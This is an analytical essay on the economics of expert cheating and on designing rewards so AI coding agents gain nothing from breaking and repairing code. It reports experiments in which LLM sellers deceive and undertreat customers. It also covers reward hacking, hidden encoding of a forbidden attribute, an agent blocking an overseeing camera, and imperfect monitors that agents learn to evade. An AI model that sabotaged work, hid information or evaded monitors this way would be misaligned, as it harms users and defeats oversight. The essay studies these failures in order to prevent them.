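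Both field studies measured whether mentioning another opinion changes an expert's behavior, but not what a customer would save by collecting two offers and choosing the better one. Bindra and colleagues cite a 2016 laboratory experiment in which second opinions did make the market more efficient, so second opinions may work better when customers can compare offers than when they only mention another opinion.

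### Separating diagnosis from treatment

An expert who diagnoses but doesn't treat has no repair to sell. *Credence Goods, Costly Diagnosis, and Subjective Evaluation* (Bester and Dahm, 2014) analyzes when diagnosis and treatment need to be separated. In its model, an expert can make a diagnosis more reliable by working harder, but the customer can't observe the effort or the result. If a cheap treatment fails, the customer gets the expensive one later. Only the customer knows whether the cheap treatment worked, so payment can depend on what the customer reports, but not directly on whether the treatment worked.

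They prove that a contract of this kind can always produce the efficient outcome if the discount rate is zero (a discount factor of 1). The customer then loses nothing by waiting, so a failed first attempt wastes only the cost of the cheap treatment. A driver with a second car can try a new gasket and come back next month if the cooler still leaks, but one who needs the car every day loses more by waiting. As the loss from waiting grows, the efficient outcome is achievable in fewer cases. Hiring one agent to diagnose and another to treat makes it achievable in every case, even when customers lose by waiting.

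In the 1990s, doctors in Taiwan both prescribed and sold drugs, and by unofficial estimates half of what they charged for drugs was profit. Starting in March 1997, the government stopped doctors in some cities from selling drugs unless they hired a pharmacist to work in the clinic. Nearly 60 percent of clinics did so, and their prescribing hardly changed. In clinics without a pharmacist, drug spending per visit fell by 12 to 36 percent compared with cities outside the reform. Clinics chose whether to hire a pharmacist, so those that didn't may already have depended less on drug sales. Total health spending per visit did not fall, partly because the government had raised consultation fees to compensate doctors.

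South Korea went further in July 2000 and banned doctors from selling drugs to outpatients. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality's *Prohibiting physicians from dispensing drugs reduces overall drug use and inappropriate prescribing* summarizes a study of 50,999 illnesses treated at 1,372 clinics before and after the ban. The share of patients with viral illnesses who received antibiotics, which don't work against viruses, fell from 80.8 to 72.8 percent. For bacterial illnesses, it fell only from 91.6 to 89.7 percent. One would expect this pattern if profit had encouraged unnecessary prescriptions, but the ban took effect nationwide at once and the study had no comparison group.

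However, most patients with viral illnesses still received antibiotics. *Antibiotic Control Policies in South Korea, 2000-2013* (2016) reports that prescribing for colds and similar infections fell from 72.9 percent in 2002 to 42.7 percent in 2013. By then, the government was also reviewing doctors' prescriptions and publishing information about quality, so separating prescribing from dispensing may not explain most of the decline.

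*Pharmaceutical Reform In South Korea And The Lessons It Provides* (Kim and Ruger, 2008) describes how doctors and hospitals made up for the lost income. Doctors threatened to close their clinics, and the government raised outpatient consultation fees by 72 percent and prescribing fees fivefold. The average clinic's annual income rose from 299 million won in 1998 to 338 million in 2001. Hospitals sold more services that had unregulated fees and weren't covered by insurance. These services grew from 19 to 26 percent of general hospitals' profits.

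The average number of drugs prescribed per case fell only slightly, from 6.09 to 5.80, while the cost of drugs per case rose by about 12 percent. Doctors had switched to more expensive brands, and foreign drug companies were giving doctors sizable noncash benefits. Kim and Ruger also question whether antibiotic use fell, because production and imports of antibiotics kept rising. But those national totals don't show how often doctors prescribed antibiotics for viral illnesses.

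Separation could stop an expert from causing faults, but only if it splits the work that can cause a fault from the work of fixing it. Suppose an independent inspector diagnoses every car, but the garage still does both servicing and repairs. A mechanic who breaks a gasket during a service will still get the repair, because the inspector will correctly find that the gasket is broken. Using separate garages for servicing and repairs would remove the motive, as long as the two don't share profits. Taiwan's in-house pharmacists show how easily a business can keep the profit after a formal separation.

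### Flat payment

A flat payment removes the extra income from extra work. In the 2011 experiment, some sellers effectively chose one by posting a price of 8 for both treatments, and under verifiability alone they never overtreated. When sellers kept the expensive treatment at 8 but posted a lower price for the cheap one, overtreatment rose, reaching 38 percent when the cheap treatment cost 4.

A flat price has the side effect of undertreatment. When the customer pays 8 points for either treatment, the seller makes 6 on the one that is cheap to provide and 2 on the expensive one. A flat price therefore needs to be combined with liability, as does the fixed maintenance fee. The laboratory's flat price applied only to customers who came in for treatment, so unlike the maintenance fee, it wouldn't remove the motive for sabotage.

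Controls on drug budgets have had mixed results. When Germany introduced budget limits in 1993, spending on prescription drugs fell by 25 percent but returned to its earlier level within a year.

### Claude as a seller

Erlei had people and a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024), play one round of the same game, with the same treatment costs and probabilities. Four sellers competed for four customers, and a seller with no customers earned nothing. Erlei gave some of the model sellers no objective and told others to maximize their own payoff, to care only about fairness, or to maximize the combined payoff of seller and customer.

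When language models played both sellers and customers, no customer traded under the free-market or verifiability rules, whatever the seller's objective. Under liability, every customer traded. Sellers given no objective often planned to cheat, and those told to maximize their own payoff planned to cheat whenever it would increase that payoff. Sellers told to be fair or to maximize the total payoff were mostly honest in the free market, but customers still didn't trade because they could see the prices and not the seller's objective.

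People trusted each other more. About 65 percent of human customers traded with human sellers under the free-market and verifiability rules, and about 80 percent did under liability. Only 15 to 20 percent of the sellers overcharged, although about 30 percent planned to cheat at least one customer in some way.

Erlei then had human customers face Claude sellers that were told to maximize their own payoff. In the free market, 44 to 50 percent of customers traded, depending on what data Claude had received, compared with 66 percent when the sellers were human. The table shows how much of the possible income each market achieved and how much of it went to customers. Its Claude figures are for sellers that received only instructions.

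| Rule | Possible income achieved: human sellers | Claude sellers | Customers' share of earnings: human sellers | Claude sellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free market | 61% | 37% | 70% | 41% |
| Verifiability | 65% | 39% | 73% | 56% |
| Liability | 84% | 84% | 66% | 38% |

Liability removed the difference in total income, but Claude kept a larger share by charging everyone the higher price.

In another version, Claude's prompt included 300 earlier choices by human customers and the prices they had seen. Under verifiability, Claude posted prices of 4 and 8, the equal markups that theory associates with honesty. About 67 percent of customers were willing to trade with it, similar to the share for human sellers. Claude gave all of them the cheap treatment, including those who needed the expensive one, although it would have earned just as much from either.

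### Showing customers the objective

Erlei also let human sellers hand their decisions to Claude, and most did. When sellers could choose Claude's objective, a small majority picked fairness or the total payoff over their own profit.

In the free market, telling customers which objective each seller had chosen raised the share who traded from 66 to 80 percent. Market income rose from 52 to 74 percent of what was possible. The share of customers choosing a self-interested Claude seller fell from 53 to 11 percent, while the share choosing one that maximized the total payoff rose from 20 to 58 percent.

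This remedy has no close equivalent among mechanics, who can't show a customer their motives. The remedy has two weaknesses. The first is that sellers have a reason to hide the objective or lie about it, so in a real market someone would have to check. Free-market sellers earned the most, 1.9 points each, when Claude was self-interested and customers didn't know it, compared with 1.5 when sellers chose the objective and customers could see it. The second is that an objective can permit some kinds of cheating. When models played both roles under liability, Claude sellers told to maximize the total payoff overcharged 92 percent of the time, because overcharging moves money from customer to seller without changing the total.

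### GPT-5.1 over one round and sixteen

In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) repeated the models-only game with GPT-5.1, a model from November 2025. They ran 50 single-round markets for each combination of rule and objective. The table shows the share of customers who traded.

| Seller's objective | Free market | Verifiability | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|
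| None given | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Own payoff | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Fairness | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Total payoff | nearly 100% | 100% | 100% |

Liability again worked every time. Verifiability brought customers to sellers with no objective, but it didn't protect those customers. These sellers charged about 4 for the cheap treatment and 7 for the expensive one, which made the cheap one more profitable, and they planned to undertreat. A customer who always gets the cheap treatment at that price earns 1 point on average, less than the 1.6 for staying out. The customers seem to have judged sellers by how low their prices were and ignored the incentive to undertreat.

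Erlei and Meub also ran games of 16 rounds, with 15 groups for each combination. They left out liability because it had already solved the problem in a single round. Self-interested sellers in the free market soon cut their prices, and from round 4 almost all customers traded, but the sellers kept cheating.

The next table compares these games with the 2011 results for people, using the versions with competition but no reputation. Earnings are points per round in the free market.

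| Sellers | Free market: trade | Free market: undertreatment | Verifiability: trade | Verifiability: undertreatment | Seller / customer earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 73% | 73% | 88% | 53% | 2.36 / 1.21 |
| GPT-5.1, no objective | 77% | nearly 100% | 99% | 100% | 2.04 / 1.61 |
| GPT-5.1, own payoff | 67% | 100% | 89% | 97% | 1.31 / 2.50 |
| GPT-5.1, fairness | 100% | 2% | 94% | under 1% | −0.01 / 5.55 |
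| GPT-5.1, total payoff | 100% | 6% | 100% | 3% | −0.82 / 6.23 |

The seller's objective mattered far more than verifiability. Sellers given no objective or a selfish one undertreated almost every major problem under both rules, while those told to be fair or to maximize the total payoff rarely undertreated. But the sellers told to be fair often overtreated, and those told to maximize the total payoff lost money in the free market.

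Reputation did little to reduce undertreatment by the models. When customers could recognize sellers in the free market, undertreatment fell to 87 percent for sellers with no objective and stayed at 100 percent for self-interested ones. Customers also crowded toward the cheapest seller. In the free market, a GPT-5.1 seller with any customers typically had three or four, compared with one or two in the human experiment.

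The earnings of the self-interested sellers and their customers should be read with more caution. Erlei and Meub report that in the free market, reputation reduced these customers' earnings from 2.50 to 0.87 points per round. Luck in who got which problem explains most of the difference. These sellers gave everyone the cheap treatment with or without reputation, so a customer's result depended mostly on having a minor problem. The published prices and earnings imply that about 69 percent of the customers who traded had minor problems without reputation, and about 48 percent with it. If half had had minor problems in both versions, customers would have earned about 1.2 points without reputation and 1.1 with it.

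The same is true of some comparisons between rules, so the rates of trade and undertreatment are better evidence than earnings. Total gains are also hard to compare with those in the human experiment, because human sellers received 1.6 points when they had no customers and the models received nothing.

### Prompted models are not trained ones

Neither study trained a model on the payoffs. The sellers read the rules and, in most versions, one sentence stating their objective. The results show how a model responds to an instruction, which may differ from what it would learn over thousands of rewarded episodes. Training might teach a seller told to be fair to undertreat if undertreatment kept earning more reward. It might also teach a seller that cheats by default to stop if cheated customers left, but the GPT-5.1 customers mostly stayed. Both models are also older than today's best.

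The sellers couldn't cause a problem either, because every customer already had one and chance decided whether it was minor or major. A high rate of undertreatment shows that a model will exploit a customer who knows less, but not that it would break something to create work.

A seller who tried to maximize the total payoff to both sides would have a reason not to sabotage. Payments between seller and customer cancel out in the total, so a repair adds only the value it restores, minus its cost. In the garage example, a mechanic who breaks a sound gasket and replaces it gains 1, but the driver pays 4 and ends up with the same working car. The total falls by 3, so a mechanic trying to maximize it would leave the gasket alone.

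## Can a reward be written so that breaking things never pays?

A reward formula is like a payment contract, except that the designer sets every term and the agent can't refuse. If the scoring system can detect every defect, the designer can easily write a formula that gives the agent nothing extra for breaking something and then repairing it. Hidden defects are harder to handle because rewarding the agent for finding them also gives it a reason to plant them.

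### Seven contracts for the same job

Suppose the billing software already has a bug in its tax routine, and a failing test shows it. The agent can add the export function and do nothing else. It can also repair the tax routine, which takes one extra turn. Or it can leave the tax routine alone and instead break and repair the date routine, which takes two extra turns. The company counts the job as finished if the export function works and every test that passed at the start still passes. Finishing earns a reward of 1, with no discounting.

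| Contract | Export function only | Also repairs the old bug | Also breaks and repairs the date routine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward only | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| +0.2 per repair | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| +0.2 per repair, −0.2 per new defect | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| +0.2 for the first repair only | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| +0.2 per repair, but only if the job is finished | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Outcome reward, −0.01 per extra turn | 1.0 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
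| Outcome reward, −0.2 per defect open at the end | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

Only two of these contracts reward the useful repair without rewarding the sabotage. One subtracts as much reward for a new defect as it adds for a repair, and the other bases the reward on the number of defects left at the end. They are two versions of the same contract, since their totals always differ by 0.2.

### Paying only for the outcome

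With an outcome reward alone, the agent gains nothing by breaking the date routine, but it also gains nothing by repairing the tax routine. Training also doesn't remove a detour the agent already takes. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a report on a model for scientific work, warns that outcome-only credit can reinforce unnecessary recovery attempts in sessions that eventually succeed. The model's developers reduce or reverse the credit for messages with errors that software can detect, such as invalid or repeated tool calls. A tidy repair of a fault the agent had just caused would probably pass those checks.

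The main drawback of outcome rewards is slow learning. They are hard to hack if the checker is trustworthy, as *VeriGate* (2026) notes, but they don't show which steps helped. Wang and colleagues trained agents to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal on a small grid. Agents given only the final reward succeeded in 2.3 percent of episodes at the end of training, compared with 97.6 percent for agents given extra rewards that a language model had written and then revised.

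*RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) notes that an outcome reward also provides no learning signal in group-relative training when every attempt fails, which is common early on, or when every attempt succeeds, which is common later.

### Charging for new defects

In the earlier example of four attempts at one task, the careless attempt earned 1.4 because it made and fixed two bugs. If the company also subtracts 0.2 for each new bug, that attempt earns 1.0 like the others, and training no longer favors it.

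Li and Shi tested penalties for harmful actions on command-line tasks, using a small model and five training runs for each method. An automatic check penalized destructive commands, such as deleting a whole directory or dropping a database, and applied the penalty to the command itself rather than to the whole attempt.

| | Outcome reward only | Outcome reward and penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions per episode | 3.71 | 0.66 |
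| Productive actions per episode | about 4 | about 13 |
| Tasks solved | 12.2% | 9.7% |

The difference in tasks solved is small enough to be due to chance. The model was too weak to solve most of the tasks, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether the penalty would hold back a capable agent.

A penalty can also teach an agent to do nothing. When Li and Shi removed the outcome reward and kept only the penalty, task success fell to zero in every run. They advise designers to penalize specific bad actions but never a lack of progress, because an agent can most easily avoid unproductive steps by not acting at all.

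Their penalties are permanent, which makes sense for a deleted database but not for ordinary programming. An agent that renames a widely used function may break 30 tests until it updates the rest of the code. Under the symmetric contract, it loses 6 points and gets them back when the tests pass again. If the loss were permanent, it would learn to avoid such changes, even useful ones.

Li and Shi also pair each penalty with a credit for the correct behavior, such as meeting a precondition before acting. This credit could bring back the original problem if the agent can create the need for the rewarded action. Li and Shi recommend choosing targets that are hard to game, and they phase out the extra rewards once the agent reliably follows the rules.

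### Limiting the bonus

Rewarding only one repair per task limits how much the agent can gain from sabotage, but the agent still gains from creating and repairing the first defect. The limit slows learning only slightly, because the agent still gets some guidance toward its first repair.

A cap can also ensure that finishing the job matters most. *Lean4AgenticRL* (Wang, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) divides a coding agent's work into stages and scores each +1 or −1, partly using a language model as judge. A successful attempt earns 1 plus half its overall stage score, and a failed one earns −1 plus a fifth of it. Success therefore earns between 0.5 and 1.5 and failure between −1.2 and −0.8, so good stage scores can't lift a failed attempt above a successful one.

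The cap doesn't determine which successful attempt scores highest, and a repair bonus does its harm by changing that ranking. The stage scores apply only when none of the attempts at a task succeed or at least 75 percent do, because the outcome reward gives less stable guidance in those cases. When almost every attempt in a group succeeds, the stage scores account for most of the differences between the attempts' scores.

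The same paper describes a loophole similar to the billing company's. If the judge's criteria include repeated attempts to fix and retry, the agent can meet them by running the same test several times. The researchers added automatic penalties for repeated commands and for commands that do nothing. These checks can only subtract reward. But if an agent broke a routine and then repaired it, the fix and the retry would both be real, and there would be no repeated command to penalize.

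### Paying for steps only if the result is right

Many designers put a condition, or gate, on process rewards, so that the agent receives them only if the final result is correct. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior-GRPO*, a paper they later retitled *ReCode*, used a gate to train a model that writes out its reasoning before its code. A second model scores the reasoning between 0 and 1. The total reward is

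R = R_format + R_outcome + [1 if all tests pass, otherwise 0] × R_reasoning

The format reward is 1 if the answer has the required layout, and the outcome reward is 1 if all the tests pass. The model's average score on a set of coding benchmarks was 50.4 before training, 54.9 after training without the reasoning reward, and 58.5 after training with the gated version.

Fan and colleagues also tried adding the reasoning score without a gate. The score rose to nearly 1.0 within 50 training steps, while the model's coding stopped improving. Multiplying the reasoning score by the share of tests passed worked better than having no gate but worse than requiring every test to pass.

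Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *OPENREWARD*, found that both too little and too much process reward cause trouble. They trained a model to decide which of two long answers is better, using search tools to check facts. Their reward is

R = R_correct + [1 if the judgment is correct, otherwise 0] × λ × R_tool

where R_tool rewards choosing a suitable search tool and λ is its weight, normally 0.5. With only the reward for correct judgments, the model became lazy. It avoided the tools, wrote shorter answers and judged less accurately. With the tool reward but no gate, it searched too much, probably because it earned reward for good tool choices even when its judgment was wrong. Doubling λ while keeping the gate made no statistically significant difference, so the condition on the tool reward mattered more than its size.

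Neither experiment tested sabotage, and a gate does little to prevent it. Take the earlier contract with 10 for finishing, 1 per repair and a discount factor of 0.99, under which the best policy was to break and repair the date routine forever. If the company holds back all the bonuses until the job is finished, cycling forever earns nothing. But an agent that finishes after n cycles earns

0.99²ⁿ × (10 + n)

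The return peaks at about 22 after about 40 cycles, compared with 10 for finishing immediately. The gate makes the agent deliver working software, but only after breaking and repairing it about 40 times.

When every attempt is correct, the gated reward still scores some higher than others. Fan and colleagues see this as an advantage, but it helps only if the extra reward measures something like good reasoning rather than the number of repairs.

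Gating also slows learning on hard tasks. *What Broke & Why* reports that a gate stopped the reward hacking in its training run, but only because the model often earned partial credit for its answers. If almost every attempt fails, the gate withholds nearly all the process rewards, so the model can't learn from them. The book recommends training on worked examples first, giving partial credit, or starting with easier tasks.

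Another option is to remove the process reward partway through training. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) describes video-editing agents whose process reward kept rising after update 30 while their outcome reward fell. Lowering the process reward's weight to zero between updates 20 and 30 largely solved this. The agents then averaged 0.568 across three types of task, compared with 0.559 for agents trained only on outcomes. For the billing agent, removing the process reward would end the reward for sabotage, but a habit it had learned might remain, since an outcome reward alone doesn't discourage the detour.

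Some systems use no gate at all. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) simply adds a judge's score for each step to the outcome reward.

### Charging for time and tools

A penalty for each turn makes breaking and repairing code less rewarding, but it does the same to useful work. Suppose the company gives a reward of 0.2 per repair and no penalty for new defects. Breaking and repairing the date routine takes two turns, so a penalty of more than 0.1 per turn makes the net reward negative. With that penalty, the agent also loses reward by repairing any old bug that takes two or more turns, and most real bugs take longer to repair than one the agent has just planted.

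A small penalty is more useful when it only has to break a tie. With a penalty of 0.01 per extra turn, the symmetric contract gives 1.0 for the export function alone, 1.19 for also repairing the old bug and 0.98 for the sabotage, so sabotage earns less than just doing the job.

Even a small penalty can encourage an agent to skip checks, as with Cursor's penalties for extra turns. Hu and colleagues' model searched too little with an outcome reward alone, even though searching carried no penalty.

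### The hidden-defect dilemma

The symmetric contract works if the number of failing tests equals the number of defects. But suppose a rounding bug has been in the billing software for a year and no test covers it. If the agent writes a test that exposes the bug, the number of failing tests rises by one and the agent loses 0.2. Repairing the bug only earns the 0.2 back. If the agent succeeds in repairing such bugs with probability p, its expected reward for looking is

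−0.2 × (1 − p)

This is never positive, and the search also takes time, so the agent learns not to look.

The company could stop penalizing the agent for failures that a new test exposes, or it could give a reward of 0.1 for each one. The table shows the total reward the agent would receive, including the 0.2 for any repair. In the last column, the agent plants the bug in code that no test covers, so it receives no penalty at that point.

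| Rule for a newly exposed failure | Doesn't look | Finds a real bug and repairs it | Finds a real bug but can't repair it | Plants a bug, exposes it and repairs it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge 0.2 | 0 | 0 | −0.2 | 0 |
| No charge | 0 | +0.2 | 0 | +0.2 |
| Pay 0.1 | 0 | +0.3 | +0.1 | +0.3 |

Under every rule, a planted bug earns as much as a real one, because the scoring system records the same events in both cases. Changing the amounts can't solve this. The company needs more information, such as when the bug entered the code.

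The company could also measure defects itself, using tests that the agent never sees. It would run them before and after the job and reward any improvement. Exposing a bug would then not lower the agent's reward, repairing an existing bug would raise it if the hidden tests cover that bug, and planting a bug and then repairing it would leave the score unchanged. But the agent would still have no reason to look for bugs that the company's tests would miss.

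A flat fee leads to undertreatment because a mechanic paid the same amount each month has no reason to repair leaks. Similarly, an agent rewarded only for outcomes has no reason to look for hidden bugs. The symmetric contract is worse because it penalizes the agent for revealing those bugs, like fining the mechanic for every leak they report. In the economic model, liability prevents neglect because the driver can see that the car still leaks, but it can't prevent neglect of the rounding bug, which nobody has noticed. The company may have to accept some neglect to avoid rewarding sabotage, like the patient who did best by paying the dentist a flat fee and putting up with careless work.

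### The vase on the conveyor belt

Agents can also damage things that no test covers, and a designer can't list everything an agent should leave alone. Some researchers therefore subtract a general penalty from the reward when the agent changes the environment. The penalty measures how far the current state is from a baseline state used for comparison. A poorly chosen baseline can give the agent an incentive to cause damage.

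Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, show this with a vase on a conveyor belt. The vase will break if it reaches the end, and the agent earns 50 for taking it off. The total reward at each step is

r − β × d

where r is the task reward, d is the distance from the baseline and β sets the size of the penalty.

One natural baseline is what would have happened if the agent had done nothing since the start. In that case the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counts as a change, and the agent receives a penalty at every step the vase stays intact. Suppose the penalty is 1 per step and 18 steps remain after the rescue. Leaving the vase safe gives the agent 50 − 18 = 32. If it puts the vase back and the vase breaks three steps later, the agent loses only 3 and gets 47. The agent collects its reward for preventing damage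 and then causes the damage to avoid further penalties, which Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting.

Simple agents trained in this environment, with 20 runs for each version of the penalty. With the do-nothing baseline, the agent learned to put the vase back under most versions. An agent with no penalty almost always left the vase safe.

Comparing the current state with the starting state prevented offsetting but could make the agent interfere with what people were doing. In another test, the belt carried a dish of sushi toward a hungry person. With two of the three kinds of penalty, the agent learned to take the sushi off the belt, because eating it would have been an irreversible change. A coding agent with this baseline might undo a colleague's work for the same reason.

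#### A baseline that moves with the agent

The stepwise baseline compares the current state with the state that would have resulted if the agent had skipped only its last action. The agent is penalized once, when it takes the vase off the belt, and putting the vase back doesn't cancel that penalty. The agent left the vase safe under every version of the penalty that used this baseline.

The comparison also has to include later effects. A vase is still intact when the agent puts it on the belt, and by the time it breaks, doing nothing on the last step would not have saved it. Krakovna and colleagues therefore simulate what would happen from each of the two states if the agent did nothing more, and penalize the difference immediately.

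If the billing agent breaks the date routine, a stepwise baseline penalizes it at that step, because the routine would have kept working if the agent had done nothing. But the agent can still earn any repair bonus, so the penalty has to be at least as large as the bonus.

The stepwise baseline also removes a useful incentive to undo harmful actions. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna et al., 2020) describes an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The baseline penalizes the agent for the predicted damage when it opens the door, whether or not it then closes it, so the agent has no reason to close it. A coding agent that turns off a safety check to move some data would likewise gain nothing by turning the check back on.

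#### Paying for the state of the vase

The 2020 paper suggests going back to the do-nothing baseline and changing the task reward instead. The agent would earn 1 at every step when the vase is intact, rather than a single reward for rescuing it. Putting the vase back would lose the agent all the later rewards, so it would leave the vase safe as long as the reward per step is larger than the penalty. It would also have a reason to close the door. Russell and Norvig's reward for each clean square works the same way.

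*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) raises three objections. A reward large enough to stop the agent from undoing its work may also be large enough to make it ignore the side effects of preserving that work. Many tasks have no clear finished state to reward. And an agent that keeps receiving reward after the job is done has a reason to avoid being switched off. The last objection also applies to rewarding a maintenance agent for every hour without a leak.

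Lindner and colleagues consider offsetting an unsolved problem. They propose identifying which changes are consequences of completing the task, such as the vase surviving, and preventing the agent from undoing those changes but not others. They also note that doing nothing isn't always a safe baseline, because a driver who does nothing on a highway will probably crash. The same problem arises with software that needs constant attention.

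### Training each step without later rewards

The edit at turn 3 that breaks the date routine earns no reward by itself. Training reinforces it only by giving it some credit for the repair at turn 7, and a designer can remove that credit.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a method that does this. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The agent learns to choose each action for the reward of that step alone:

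r_MONA = r_immediate + r_approval

The approval comes from an overseer, either a person or another model, who predicts how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The overseer must not base the approval on what happens later. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer.

In the billing example, the overseer would see an edit to a date routine that the export function doesn't need, and would have no reason to approve it. The repair at turn 7 might earn approval, but none of that reward would be credited to the edit at turn 3. In the general condition for profitable sabotage, the discount factor is zero, so a later repair bonus adds nothing to the reward for causing the defect. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained this way has no incentive to influence later states or rewards. It still has an incentive to influence the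 approval for its current action, for example by describing an unnecessary edit as essential.

#### What the experiments found

All three experiments involved cheating that took more than one step, though none involved an agent that broke something to repair it. Ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA used the same rewards in each comparison.

In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten test cases for a programming problem and then a program to solve it. A language model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered, and the program's score depended on passing those tests. Ordinary training taught the model to write correct but trivial tests, such as a set that all had the same answer. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on separate, high-quality tests. Training with MONA produced better programs, though the measured reward was lower.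 As in the hidden-defect dilemma, the ordinarily trained model had learned not to look for faults in its own work.

In the second experiment, the model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then approved or rejected the loan using only the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, but cash flow did so only 70 percent of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to encode nationality in the tone of the summary. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favorably and an English applicant's identical finances with suspicion. With MONA, nationality did not affect the model's decisions, and it scored about as well as possible without that information.

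In the third, an agent on a small grid earned a reward of 1 for pushing a box into a hole. A camera was supposed to end the episode after the first box went in. Agents that took enough later steps into account learned to block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole. The MONA agent pushed in only one box.

The method stopped working when approval depended on results. In the loan task, the researchers replaced the overseer's judgment with the score that a fixed copy of the model earned from each summary. The agent went back to hiding the nationality in its summaries because the fixed copy responded to the nationality. The billing agent would also regain its motive for sabotage if a company approved its edits by simulating the rest of the job and counting the repairs.

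#### What MONA gives up

An agent trained with MONA can't learn a good strategy that its overseer fails to recognize. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. In January 2025, they advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, which they thought developers could still monitor well enough. Models have become far more capable since, so that advice may no longer hold.

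MONA also needs an overseer to judge every step. With as many attempts per update as in the BugPilot training, and about 40 steps per attempt, that would be about 20,000 judgments per update. In practice, the overseer would have to be another model, which the agent might learn to fool.

The method doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming experiment, the agent could still write a program that simply stored the expected answers. A coding agent that can run a long script in one turn could break and repair a routine within that turn, so the steps must be short enough for the overseer to check.

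MONA also doesn't change the outer loop, which created the incentive in Krueger and colleagues' population-based training. A company that trained every action with MONA but chose between versions of its agent by their monthly success rates could still end up with the careless one.

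## Can a defect be traced back and charged to the agent that caused it?

A company that can trace bugs to the edits that introduced them can reward an agent for repairing old bugs and penalize it for repairing its own. Whether this works depends on how often the tracing is right.

*Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974; first published in 1968) gave the standard economic analysis of deterrence. A person commits an offense if the expected benefit, after allowing for the chance and severity of punishment, is greater than that of spending the time on something else. To deter an agent, the chance of blame times the penalty must exceed what the agent gains from sabotage.

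### How accurate does the blame have to be?

Suppose the billing company rewards the agent with 1 point per repair. Planting and repairing a bug takes extra turns, which reduce the reward by 0.1, for a net gain of 0.9. Repairing a natural bug is harder and reduces the reward by 0.4, for a net gain of 0.6. After each repair, a tracing program checks whether the agent caused the bug, and the company subtracts a penalty if the program flags it. The program flags 80 percent of planted bugs but also wrongly flags 10 percent of natural ones.

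| Penalty | Average gain from a planted bug | Average gain from a natural bug |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.1 | +0.5 |
| 2 | −0.7 | +0.4 |
| 7 | −4.7 | −0.1 |

Any penalty between about 1.1 and 6 deters sabotage and still leaves honest repair worthwhile. If the program caught only 10 percent of planted bugs, the penalty would have to exceed 9 to deter sabotage, and the agent would then lose reward by repairing natural bugs too. With these numbers, a penalty can work only if the program blames the agent for planted bugs more than 1.5 times as often as for natural ones.

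Tracing costs money, as policing does. Becker showed that if offenders are indifferent to risk, a government can catch fewer of them and punish those it catches more severely without increasing crime. The company might likewise hope to trace only one repair in ten and multiply the penalty by ten.

Becker's trade, a larger penalty to make up for a lower chance of being caught, fails under the original version of GRPO. That version divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so a lone attempt that scores differently from the rest gets an advantage of the same size however large the difference. A penalty of 20 therefore discourages sabotage no more than a penalty of 2. If the company traces one repair in ten, training reinforces the sabotage nine times for every time it discourages it. Training discourages a lone saboteur overall only if the saboteur is more likely than not to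 be blamed. In versions of GRPO that don't divide by the standard deviation, Becker's trade works on average.

### Penalizing or discarding

A company could also discard any attempt that looks like sabotage, so that the model never learns from it. Researchers compared this with penalties by training a small model, Qwen3-4B, on programming problems with a loophole that let it replace the function that tested its code. When they did nothing to prevent this, the trained model cheated on about 79 percent of new problems.

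With a perfectly accurate monitor, penalties reduced cheating to about zero and discarding reduced it to 0.9 percent. Models trained with either method also solved more problems than a model trained without the loophole.

The researchers then made the monitor wrong 10 percent of the time. With penalties, the agent still learned to cheat in one of three training runs. A correct program earned 3 points, plus 0.5 for its format. The penalty was 3, so a cheating attempt earned 0.5 if the monitor caught it and 3.5 if it didn't. That averaged 0.8, which explains the cheating, since an honest but wrong program earned 0.5. The researchers calculated that a penalty of 4 would have lowered the average for cheating to −0.1.

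Discarding the attempts that the monitor catches protects less well, because the agent isn't penalized for them. In the billing example, the agent would still gain an average of 0.18 from planting a bug if 80 percent of planted bugs were discarded. Cursor had a similar problem when it discarded examples with broken tool calls.

Inaccurate monitors also made the model a worse programmer, because they flagged honest work. A language-model judge was right only about half the time during training. Penalizing the work it flagged still gave some protection against cheating, but the model learned much less about programming. When flagged work was discarded instead, the model learned to cheat in two of three runs. At equal accuracy, discarding flagged work reduced programming performance by about 2.3 percentage points less than penalizing it. Agents may also learn to evade an imperfect monitor.

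These results come from a small model with three runs per setting, and the model cheated on tests rather than planting bugs. They support using penalties when the monitor is accurate. If the monitor often flags honest work as cheating, a company has to choose between more cheating and less learning.

### What software offers that a garage doesn't

To catch a mechanic breaking parts, researchers would have to mark the parts beforehand and examine them afterwards. But a training system can log every edit, command and test result, and save a copy of the software after each turn. If the date routine's test passes on the copy from turn 2 and fails on the copy from turn 3, the edit at turn 3 broke it. The company can find a single break among 40 turns in about six test runs by testing the middle copy and halving the range each time.

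Saved copies also help with the hidden-defect dilemma, in which a planted bug and a real one earned the same reward. When the agent writes a test that exposes a bug, the company can run that test on the copy saved before the agent started. If the test fails, the bug is old and the agent deserves credit for finding it. If it passes, the agent probably introduced the bug. This check doesn't work if the test needs the new export function, which the old copy lacks. The agent would also get credit for any bug it planted during an earlier job.

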